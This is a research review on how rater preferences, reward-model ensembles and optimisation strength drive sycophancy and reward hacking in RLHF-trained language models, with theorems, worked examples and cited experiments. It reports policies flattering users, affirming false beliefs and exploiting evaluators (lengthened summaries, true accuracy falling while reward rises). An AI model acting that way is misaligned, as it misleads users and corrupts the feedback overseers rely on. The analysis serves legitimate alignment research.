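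For an ensemble, the practical difference between lists and length is the source of the members' agreement. Where the labels are uninformative, each member's score depends on how its pretraining and seed lead it to extrapolate. The policies trained against two of the members did not turn half their answers into lists, which suggests that the extrapolation was not inevitable. More varied members, or a more pessimistic rule than the mean, might have prevented it, but this is a guess because the researchers tracked only the mean. It is also possible that all five members rewarded lists but two of the policies happened not to learn to use them.

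When the labels contain a preference, the ensemble's members agree because they have all learned it. Making the members more varied should then help less, because a reward model that failed to learn the preference would fit the data worse.

A reward model may learn to favor a feature directly from one dataset but only by extrapolating from another. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a newer collection that underlies many open reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on Skywork can therefore learn to favor lists without extrapolating.

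### Why flattery resembles length

Sycophancy that comes from the raters is the same kind of problem as length and copying. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, so a reward model that reproduces this preference is doing what it was trained to do. The preference can also be reasonable within the data, as the preference for length was, because users are often right.

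A slight preference among raters can change a policy a great deal. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer then has a reward about 0.2 higher. Optimal training with a KL penalty of weight λ would multiply the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/λ). At λ = 0.05, one of the settings used for dialogue, the factor is about 55. A policy that agreed in 10% of such cases before training would agree in 86% of them afterward.

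Real answers differ in more than one respect, and PPO only approximates the ideal solution, so the actual shift could be much smaller. But the calculation shows how a preference that would be hard to notice in the labels can become obvious in the policy. An ensemble doesn't remove this preference. Five members might estimate the lead at 0.15, 0.18, 0.2, 0.22 and 0.25, which average 0.2. Taking the minimum would lower the lead only to 0.15, which still multiplies the odds by 20.

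This limit on ensembles applies only if the labels favour agreement, and some do not. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. They wrote two versions of each answer, one more sycophantic than the other. The majority of three human judges favoured the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored it higher at a similar rate, although they often disagreed with the human majority about individual pairs. If raters have no overall preference for agreement, any tendency of a reward model to reward flattery must have another source, and an ensemble is more likely to average it out.

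### What more varied pretraining could change

The pretrain ensembles varied only the seed. Members built on models from different developers would differ more, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of that difference remains after training on the same labels. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama leaned more towards words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

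To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers trained reward models on a Gemma and a Llama model with the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed constant. In a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data brought the two closer together, but mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after that many.

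Ensemble members built on different base models therefore differ in what they reward, and the differences persist more than one might expect from training on identical labels. This helps against errors that come from pretraining. More training data, however, draws the members together towards whatever the raters preferred. If the raters preferred agreement, a larger dataset would make the members more alike in rewarding it. Christian and colleagues tested single words about values, so agreement with the user may not follow the same curve. The members may well converge faster on agreement, since far more comparisons in a typical dataset contain a user's opinion than contain questions like the study's, about the greatest thing ever.

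Varied pretraining could still help against flattery in one way. Labels show which answer a rater chose but not why. If agreeing answers in the data also tend to be warmer, one member could learn to reward agreement and another to reward warmth, and both would fit the comparisons about equally well. They would then disagree about a friendly answer that corrects the user. Members built from different base models may be more likely to differ in this way. This helps only if the raters' apparent preference for agreement is partly a preference for something else. If raters prefer agreement even between equally warm answers, and the data contain enough such pairs, all the members will learn to reward agreement.

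Varied ensemble members can also fail together when they share no labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned to solve grade-school maths problems. Its reward was the average of judgments of its solutions by models from four families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the true accuracy fell while the average reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. The Qwen evaluator was the model being trained, so it was not independent, and the experiment combined the judgments only by averaging them. But the other three evaluators had no such connection, and their judgments did not prevent the decline. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that members with different seeds or architectures may still make the same errors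 on the answers that optimisation finds.

### Evaluators that share the members' training data

Evaluating the reinforcement learning policies with PaLM 2 revealed more remaining reward hacking than evaluating them with T5-XXL. Under PaLM 2, win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator finetuned on the same preference data can overestimate a policy's performance.

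In their own results, the Reddit summaries that doubled in length came from a policy trained with λ = 0.01. T5-XXL gave that policy an average score of 2.04, the highest for any penalty strength with the same ensemble. The summaries may have improved in other ways, so the score is not necessarily wrong, but someone who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Like the gold model in the simulation, T5-XXL would score agreement with the user as quality if the preference labels favored it. Its higher accuracy on held-out comparisons would not make it a better measure of flattery, because the held-out labels would have the same bias.

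Splitting the labels between the training reward model and the evaluator does not solve this either. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, which revealed some overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this gap understated the overoptimisation because both reward models had the same pretraining. A preference for agreement that was equally common in both halves would not have shown up in the gap at all.

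Using PaLM 2 avoids the shared preference data, but a general language model can also be biased towards flattery. In a test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 75–85% of the time, while the majority of human raters chose it about 50% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but in that test, replacing the reward models with general language models would have made the measurement of flattery worse.

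Using models from different developers does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, particularly when they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. T5 and PaLM 2 both come from Google. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from a standard benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of much weaker open models was only 0.07. A developer who simply picks the most accurate judges may therefore end up with several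 that fail on the same answers.

For flattery, then, questions with a checkable answer, like the sums proposed for the simulation, are a safer measure than either kind of evaluator.

Eisenstein and colleagues did not test sycophancy. None of the five changes they tracked concerns the user's opinion, and two of their three tasks are summarisation, where there is usually no opinion to agree with. Their dialogue task would suit such a test, and they have released all 15 pretrained networks. Someone could finetune the five networks of one size on the dialogue comparisons, using five finetuning seeds for each, and measure the reward tilt of all 25 reward models on questions containing a false belief. Averaging a pretrain ensemble would help only to the extent that the tilt varied between pretraining seeds.

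## What raters reward when an answer agrees with the user

An ensemble cannot correct a preference that all its reward models share, so its value against sycophancy depends on how strongly raters favour answers that agree with the user. Studies so far suggest a modest preference with many exceptions.

### What 15,000 comparisons reward

Anthropic built the hh-rlhf dataset by having crowdworkers chat with an AI assistant and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, analyzed a random sample of 15,000 of these comparisons to find which qualities of an answer predicted the rater's choice.

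GPT-4 first compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision and empathy, and could call them equal. Two of the features covered agreement with the user, one for how well an answer matched the beliefs, biases and preferences the user had stated, and the other for how well it matched those the user had only implied.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression. The value φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal:

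P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores written as a weighted sum of features. The weight αᵢ measures how much feature i matters when the answers are equal on all the others. The regression was Bayesian, so it started with an assumption about the weights (here, that each was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive) and revised it using the data. That assumption pulls the estimates towards zero, so it is more likely to understate an effect than to exaggerate it.

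The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in comparisons it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicts about 72%, so the formula's features predict raters' choices nearly as well as a large network does.

No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the most predictive features when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time and when they removed other features from the analysis, though an authoritative tone counted for more in some of these checks. With a six-point effect, raters would choose the matching answer 56% of the time, all else being equal, which corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points under the Bradley–Terry formula.

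But when the user is wrong, an answer that agrees gives up truthfulness, which the regression found raters also reward. If truthfulness alone led raters to choose an answer 55% of the time (an invented figure), it would be worth 0.20 points. The agreeing answer would then lead the correction by only 0.04 points, and raters would choose it 51% of the time. That would fit the even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found when people compared more and less sycophantic answers.

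The regression can separate agreement from truthfulness only as accurately as GPT-4 labelled them. Users are often right, so answers that match their beliefs are often correct. Where GPT-4 missed a difference in truthfulness, the regression may have attributed its effect to agreement, so part of the six points could reflect a preference for correct answers. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand and thought them good, and they got similar results with Claude 2 as the labeller. But those checks would not have caught a mistake that both models made.

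### When the user is wrong

The same researchers also tested the choice between flattery and truth directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, for example that the sun is yellow when seen from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, according to how probable Claude 2 considered each one. Each prompt had three kinds of answer:

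- A bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", with no reasons.
- An explained correction, which says why the user is wrong.
- A sycophantic answer, which argues persuasively that the user is right.

A language model wrote both the explained corrections and the sycophantic answers. For each sycophantic answer, the researchers told the model to deceive the reader subtly, had it make 4,096 attempts, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the explained corrections this way, so comparing the two is a harder test than comparing a typical pair of answers in a preference dataset.

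The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on hh-rlhf, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because the bare correction was one sentence without reasons, which is a poor reply to almost any question. Corrections with explanations usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but at the hardest level the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

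For the human test, five crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction for each misconception, which gave 1,330 judgments. The workers had not written the prompts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. So the workers did not simply reward agreement, even though the falsehoods had been selected for their appeal and the workers could not check them.

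### Selecting from thousands of flattering answers

A reward model that usually prefers the truth can still select many sycophantic answers. To measure this, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, collected 4,096 of its answers to each misconception, and picked the best one in three ways. The first used Claude 2's reward model unchanged. The second used the same reward model but added a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for factual accuracy regardless of his or her beliefs and the assistant promises it. The third used an idealised "oracle" that picks a truthful answer whenever there is one.

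On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer 75% of the time, and the oracle did so about 25% of the time. So for roughly a quarter of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. For about another half, a truthful answer was available, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Adding the request for accuracy helped somewhat, even with the same reward model weights.

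Across all the misconceptions, however, answers selected with the ordinary reward model were less sycophantic than the same model's answers without selection. The reward model favored truthful answers on balance, but too weakly to prevent sycophantic answers to hard questions when the model writing them was strongly inclined to flatter.

The results were also mixed for a model that had not been told to flatter. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made it less likely to shift its factual answers towards the user's view or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy repeated such mistakes more often and increasingly adjusted its feedback on arguments to suit the user's stated opinion of them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot be its only source.

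### How people rate agreeable assistants

Existing comparisons mix agreement with everything else that differs between two answers, but an experiment can vary agreement deliberately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or gave the forum's view. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chat model that either affirmed their actions or did not.

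In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint covering two of the experiments, reports a 9% difference in quality in each, or 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined dilemmas and 0.46 for the live conversations. People who had discussed their own conflict with the affirming model also felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A company that trained on their ratings would reward replies with these effects.

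Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the study didn't measure how often they would have chosen the affirming one if they had seen both. The 9% therefore can't be converted into a reward lead like the one from the regression.

Other studies suggest that people dislike being challenged more than they enjoy being flattered. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy first, a baseline with no special instructions, and two sycophantic ones instructed to support the user mildly or strongly. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and then rated it out of five.

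| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with users' views (survey about language research) | 54.8% | 71.7% | not given here | 89.5% |
| Correct after repeated pressure from a user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

The objective version was by far the most reliable under pressure, but participants liked it least. After adjusting for other factors, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The baseline already agreed with users most of the time, and the sycophantic versions, which agreed even more, did not score significantly higher on any of the three measures.

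This is not evidence that participants prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate tests that the participants never saw. The instructions to the model also changed its tone, not just its willingness to agree, so participants may have rated the objective version lower for its tone rather than its disagreement.

Extreme flattery can lower raters' approval of an assistant. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic" replies to people in personal or work conflicts. About 500 respondents rated the replies to personal conflicts, and another 500 rated those to work conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as the replies validated the user more.

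If the raters who label preference data react in the same way, they would reward mild agreement and penalize gushing praise. A reward model would learn the penalty only if the comparisons included enough gushing answers. Otherwise it could keep giving higher scores for more praise well past the point where people stop liking it, as other reward models did with summary length.

### Noise, a common lean and shared working conditions

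"Correlated bias" is a loose term for what can go wrong in labels like these, and it covers errors that need different remedies.

Independent noise comes from unrelated slips, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. These errors largely cancel out as labels accumulate, like the randomly flipped labels in the simulation by Coste and colleagues.

A common lean is a tendency most raters share, such as choosing the agreeing answer 60% of the time when a neutral judge would choose it half the time. Raters can have the same lean without knowing or influencing each other, because they think similarly.

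Errors can also be correlated because raters share working conditions. If a contractor's instructions one month make agreement sound helpful, all its raters may favour agreement too much, while another contractor's raters may penalise it too much.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate the last two with a simple model. Write p₀ for the probability that raters prefer a certain answer under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the overall share becomes

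p̄ = p₀ + fδ.

Shifting a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points moves the share by three points, whether or not the raters' errors are correlated.

Correlation affects the precision of the result. If raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between the judgments of two members of a group, then N raters carry only as much information as

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The standard error of an evenly split vote grows from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so a dataset could appear to favour agreement by several points through bad luck. Spreading the same 1,000 raters over 100 groups of ten would bring the effective number back up to about 526. It would do nothing about a common lean.

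### Why a majority vote doesn't help

Taking the majority judgment of several people is a standard way to reduce labeling errors, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* mentions combining more people's judgments as one possible remedy for sycophancy. This works only if individual raters are less than 50% likely to prefer the agreeing answer. The table gives the probability that the majority prefers the agreeing answer when every rater decides independently.

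| Each rater prefers agreement | 1 rater | 9 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 40% | 27% | 2% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 73% | 98% |

To get the 73%, add up the probabilities that five, six, seven, eight or all nine raters choose the agreeing answer:

Σ (from k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.73,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine.

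The raters' independence makes the majority's bias toward agreement worse. If all nine always voted the same way, the majority would prefer agreement only 60% of the time, the same as a single rater. Because they decide separately, their individual quirks cancel out and their shared preference for agreement remains.

Majority voting can also strengthen the preference for agreement in the training data. If raters each favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time, a reward model trained on their individual labels would score that answer about 0.4 points higher than the alternative. A model trained on the majority labels of nine such raters would score it about 1.0 point higher.

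Extra raters do help on questions in the top row. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment tended to prefer the explained correction, and where most of them did, a majority vote would have made the labels more truthful. A company that collects nine votes for every comparison would therefore improve its labels on easy misconceptions but might make them less truthful on difficult ones.

An average can also hide how much raters differ. A rate of 56% could mean that every rater leaned slightly towards agreement, or that four fifths of them had no preference and the rest chose agreement 80% of the time. A majority vote among randomly drawn raters would behave the same way in both cases, but in the second a company could find the raters responsible and give their labels less weight. To do that, it would need to record who made each judgment and include some questions with known answers.

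### Tired or distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed their model to address the worry that stress changes what raters like. They propose that people who label data under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay redirection. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material might shift together.

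They present no data on preference raters to support this hypothesis. Their case rests mainly on reports about content moderators, who do related work under documented strain. The values for f, δ and ρ in the examples above are illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters in RLHF.

If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, and it should be strongest for prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. Only a company with records of individual raters could test the link with exposure. The hypothesis would be much less convincing if the labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

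A distressed rater might well reward a soothing answer, but that would explain only part of sycophancy. It is less clear why the same rater would reward an answer that confirms a wrong sum.

### Support or shared belief

Shapira and colleagues describe two simpler reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that is supportive and spares the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's view. Or they may hold the same false belief as the user, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them.

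The misconception experiment fits shared belief somewhat better than a taste for supportive answers. Such a taste should help the sycophantic answer on easy misconceptions as well as hard ones, but the crowdworkers became less reliable as the misconceptions became more plausible. They may also have started with no opinion and found the sycophantic argument convincing, which would produce the same pattern. Both shared belief and a taste for support could explain the results of the conflict experiments, because people discussing their own quarrel usually want support and believe they were right.

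Collecting labels from raters who know the subject would correct a bias toward agreeing with the user if it comes from shared misconceptions, but would do much less if it comes from kindness.

If shared belief is an important cause, who labels the answers should also matter. People who write a prompt usually hold the belief it expresses, while an independent rater may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent raters.

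Who labels the prompts could make a large difference. In a hypothetical case, raters who share a misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 40% of the time. If prompt writers who hold the misconception label their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 80% of the comparisons. If strangers label them and 30% share the misconception, it wins 52%. If only 10% share it, it wins 44%, so the correction is chosen more often. Independent labelling would therefore help most with rare misconceptions.

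The two human results from Anthropic are at least compatible with the conjecture. The hh-rlhf raters, who wrote the prompts themselves, somewhat favoured answers that matched their beliefs, while the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment, who judged answers to other people's prompts, tended to prefer the truth. But the two sets of comparisons differ in many other ways, including whether the user was wrong at all, so they cannot settle the question.

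A direct test would have three groups rate the same answers to the same prompts: the people who wrote the prompts, others who share the writers' false belief, and people who reject it. If raters favour agreement because they share the belief, the first two groups should favour it about equally and the third should favour the correction. If raters reward support for its own sake, all three groups should favour agreement. If the writers favoured agreement more than the others who share their belief, the difference would measure how much people enjoy being told that they themselves are right.

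## How a common rater preference reaches every member

Under ideal conditions, the raters' preferences determine exactly how strongly a reward model favours agreement. In an ICML 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues proved theorems for a single reward model that cover how labels shape the reward and how the reward shapes the policy. The argument extends to ensembles with a few extra assumptions.

### The raters' preference as a number

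When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some possible answers agree with it and others correct it. A mixed pair contains one of each. Only mixed pairs can change the reward of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones, because a comparison between two agreeing answers affects only how they rank relative to each other.

For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater drawn from the whole population prefers the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds of that choice:

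B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

The average gives more weight to answers that the starting model produces more often. Taking log-odds reverses the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry formula, so B is the average lead, in reward points, that would explain the raters' choices. The log-odds are −0.405 when P is 40%, 0 at 50%, 0.405 at 60%, and 2.94 at 95%.

B measures a preference for agreeing with whoever wrote the prompt. It can be positive both for a user who overestimates a country's crime rate and for one who underestimates it. A reward model can therefore learn to favour agreement even from a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of an issue.

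B is hard to measure directly because each pair needs many raters. If nine out of ten raters choose the agreeing answer, the estimated log-odds are 2.2, but if all ten do, the estimate is infinite. With only one label per pair, a researcher has to assume a model of how preferences vary between pairs.

### From labels to reward

Theorem 4 in the paper assumes an ideal case in which the training data are so plentiful that the reward model learns from the true probabilities, the model can assign any score to any answer, and some set of scores reproduces all the raters' probabilities exactly. In this case, the reward tilt is positive if and only if B is positive.

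The proof starts from the training loss. For any pair of answers, the expected loss is the sum of two parts. One depends only on how divided the raters are, so training can't change it. The other is the KL divergence between the raters' probability and the reward model's predicted probability, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Since some set of scores makes all the predictions match, the best reward model must match them all. For every pair that the starting model can produce, it follows that

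r(agreeing answer) − r(correcting answer) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Averaging both sides over the mixed pairs gives the reward tilt on the left and B on the right. The theorem is only about their signs, but the proof shows that the two quantities are equal.

*BA-DPO* (2026) reaches a related result for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper splits each annotator's bias into the average bias of all annotators and that annotator's deviation from it. The average depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the policy's implied reward can absorb it. The deviations depend on who labelled the comparison, which is not an input to the policy, so no policy can represent them.

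A positive B requires more than a majority of votes for agreement. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, and raters choose 80% of the agreeing answers over them 65% of the time. The other 20% of agreeing answers endorse something alarming, and raters choose those only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are

0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × (−2.94) ≈ −0.09,

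so the reward tilt is slightly negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any win rate below 100%, provided that the rare losses are severe enough.

### When no set of scores fits

Real preferences won't fit a single scale perfectly. Theorem 5 gives a margin for error under the Bradley–Terry formula. Let ε be the average difference between the raters' probabilities and the fitted model's probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all of these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

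reward tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

The margin grows as δ shrinks because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, where a small error in probability becomes a large error in reward.

For a preference of 60% (B = 0.405) and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the theorem guarantees a positive tilt if the average error is below 6.5 percentage points. If the probabilities range from 5% to 95%, the limit drops to 1.9 points. For B = 0.24, the value suggested by the regression on Anthropic's data, the two limits are 3.8 and 1.1 points. A reward model with an average error above the limit may still have a positive tilt, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

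The paper gives an example where the guarantee fails. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters prefer c to b 64% of the time, b to d 98% of the time, and d to c 94% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley–Terry fit only approximates the preferences. B is 0.316, but the fitted reward has a tilt of −0.066. B is positive only because of the 98% preference for b over d, since raters favoured the correcting answer in the other three mixed pairs. Real preferences are unlikely to be so circular, but the example shows that a positive average can depend on a few lopsided comparisons.

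### From reward to policy

Let s = 1/λ be the optimisation strength, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty, so that the ideal policy reweights each answer by e^(s·r). Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Theorem 1 gives the exact change in the share of agreeing answers:

change = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's answers, and the covariance is also taken over those answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(s·r).

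Under weak optimisation, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, and the formula simplifies. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then

change ≈ s × p(1 − p) × reward tilt.

Theorem 2 shows that if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across a set of prompts, any sufficiently weak optimisation increases sycophancy. Because of the factor p(1 − p), prompts on which the starting model is undecided have the most influence, while the model changes little on prompts where it is confident in the right answer. A tilt of a given size matters about 13 times as much when the model agrees half the time as when it agrees 2% of the time.

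Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because e^(s·r) gives much more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while correcting answers have a reward of 0 except for an excellent 5% that have a reward of 3. The tilt is +0.85. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 37% at s = 1 but falls to 13% at s = 2, because the policy shifts towards the excellent corrections. Similarly, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when correcting answers score better on average.

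For best-of-n, the corresponding result is Theorem 3:

change = n × Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. This is exact as long as there are no ties. The formula depends only on how the answers rank, so stretching or compressing the reward scale changes nothing.

### Extending the argument to ensembles

Shapira and colleagues analyse one reward model at a time. The extension to ensembles below is an inference from their theorems and is not in their paper.

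Under the assumptions of Theorem 4, the raters' probabilities determine every difference between scores, so two ensemble members that satisfy those assumptions can differ only by a constant for each prompt. Centring the scores, for instance by subtracting each member's average over the same set of answers, removes the constant and makes all the members' scores identical. Their mean, median and minimum are then the same, and a penalty for disagreement is zero.

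Real members will only come close to this limit. Suppose each member's centred score for every answer is within 0.05 points of the limit. Then the mean, median and minimum are also within 0.05 points of it, so the ensemble's tilt is within 0.1 of B. The standard deviation of such scores can't exceed 0.05, so subtracting it makes little difference.

Even without any of these assumptions, the tilt of the averaged reward equals the average of the members' tilts. Averaging can therefore reduce the effect of an unusually sycophantic member, but the ensemble will have a larger tilt than its least sycophantic member unless all the tilts are equal.

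More data doesn't remove the bias toward agreement either. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.405. An estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.20, and an estimate from 10,000 labels has a standard error of about 0.02. Both estimates are centred on 0.405, so the reward model only learns the bias more precisely from the larger dataset. Adding members trained on the same labels doesn't remove the bias or the labels' sampling error.

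### A worked example

Suppose that raters prefer agreement in 60% of mixed comparisons, and that all answers within each group have equal rewards. The agreeing answers then lead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points. At optimisation strength 5, which corresponds to λ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

e^(5 × 0.405) = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6.

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 7.6 gives odds of about 3.25, or a probability of about 76%. The result is the same for one member as for an ensemble of a hundred members that have all reached the limit.

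The next table repeats the calculation for other preferences and strengths, again starting from 30%.

| Raters prefer agreement | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 26% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 50% of the time | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% of the time | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 76% | 99.9% |

Optimisation turns a slight rater preference for agreement into near-constant flattery, but it almost eliminates flattery when raters slightly prefer corrections. Lowering the raters' preference for agreement from 55% to 45% would reduce flattery far more than adding members to the ensemble.

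These numbers hold even if rewards vary within each group, as long as the two groups' rewards have the same distribution apart from the 0.405-point shift.

For best-of-n, however, variation within the groups matters a lot. If all answers within a group get the same reward, the reward model picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n answers agrees. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen. A 51% preference among raters would give the same results, because even a slightly higher reward is enough for an answer to be picked. If rewards within each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two agrees only 35% of the time.

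An ensemble can change the outcome even when every member has the same tilt. Suppose each member also makes independent, normally distributed errors in scoring individual answers. These errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for agreeing answers and 0.3 for correcting ones. Training favors overrated answers, and more of these are agreeing ones. In the ideal solution at strength 5, a policy trained on a single member would agree 96% of the time. Training on the mean of five members would lower this to 83%, and with unlimited members it would approach 76%.

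With the two standard deviations swapped, the single member's errors mostly inflate the scores of corrections, so its policy agrees only 31% of the time. The five-member ensemble raises this to 69%. Reducing the noise brings the policy closer to what the raters prefer, so flattery increases if the errors had been masking that preference.

### Where the argument can fail

The most doubtful assumption is that there is enough data. The Bradley–Terry formula was designed for cases such as tournaments, where each competitor takes part in many comparisons, and mathematicians have studied in detail how its estimates converge in those cases. A reward model must instead score answers it has never seen. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing theory for neural networks does not transfer directly to this case, because one network must score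 all the prompts and answers. A member trained on a finite dataset may therefore not come close to the limit, especially on prompts about beliefs that rarely occur in the data.

Policy training weakens this assumption further. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the policy's summaries at intervals during reinforcement learning. The rankings diverged as training went on, particularly under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Members that rank the starting model's answers similarly can therefore rank the optimised ones differently, which gives an ensemble a chance to help. But those differences may come from length or relevance, while every member still rewards agreeing with the user.

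Trained reward models also don't reproduce the raters' probabilities very well. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to answer pairs whether annotators agreed or disagreed about them, even when the models had learned from every annotator's label. A 60% preference might therefore produce a gap much larger than 0.405. At a gap of one point, optimisation of strength 5 would raise agreement from 30% to 98%. The gaps could also be too large in favour of correction, so the finding casts doubt on the exact numbers but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

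Ensemble members with different capacities can favour agreement to different degrees. A small reward model may not detect that the user's belief is false or that an answer endorses it, so it can't reward agreement consistently. A larger one can learn to detect both and reproduce the raters' preference more accurately. If raters favour agreement, replacing weak members with more capable ones could make the ensemble more sycophantic.

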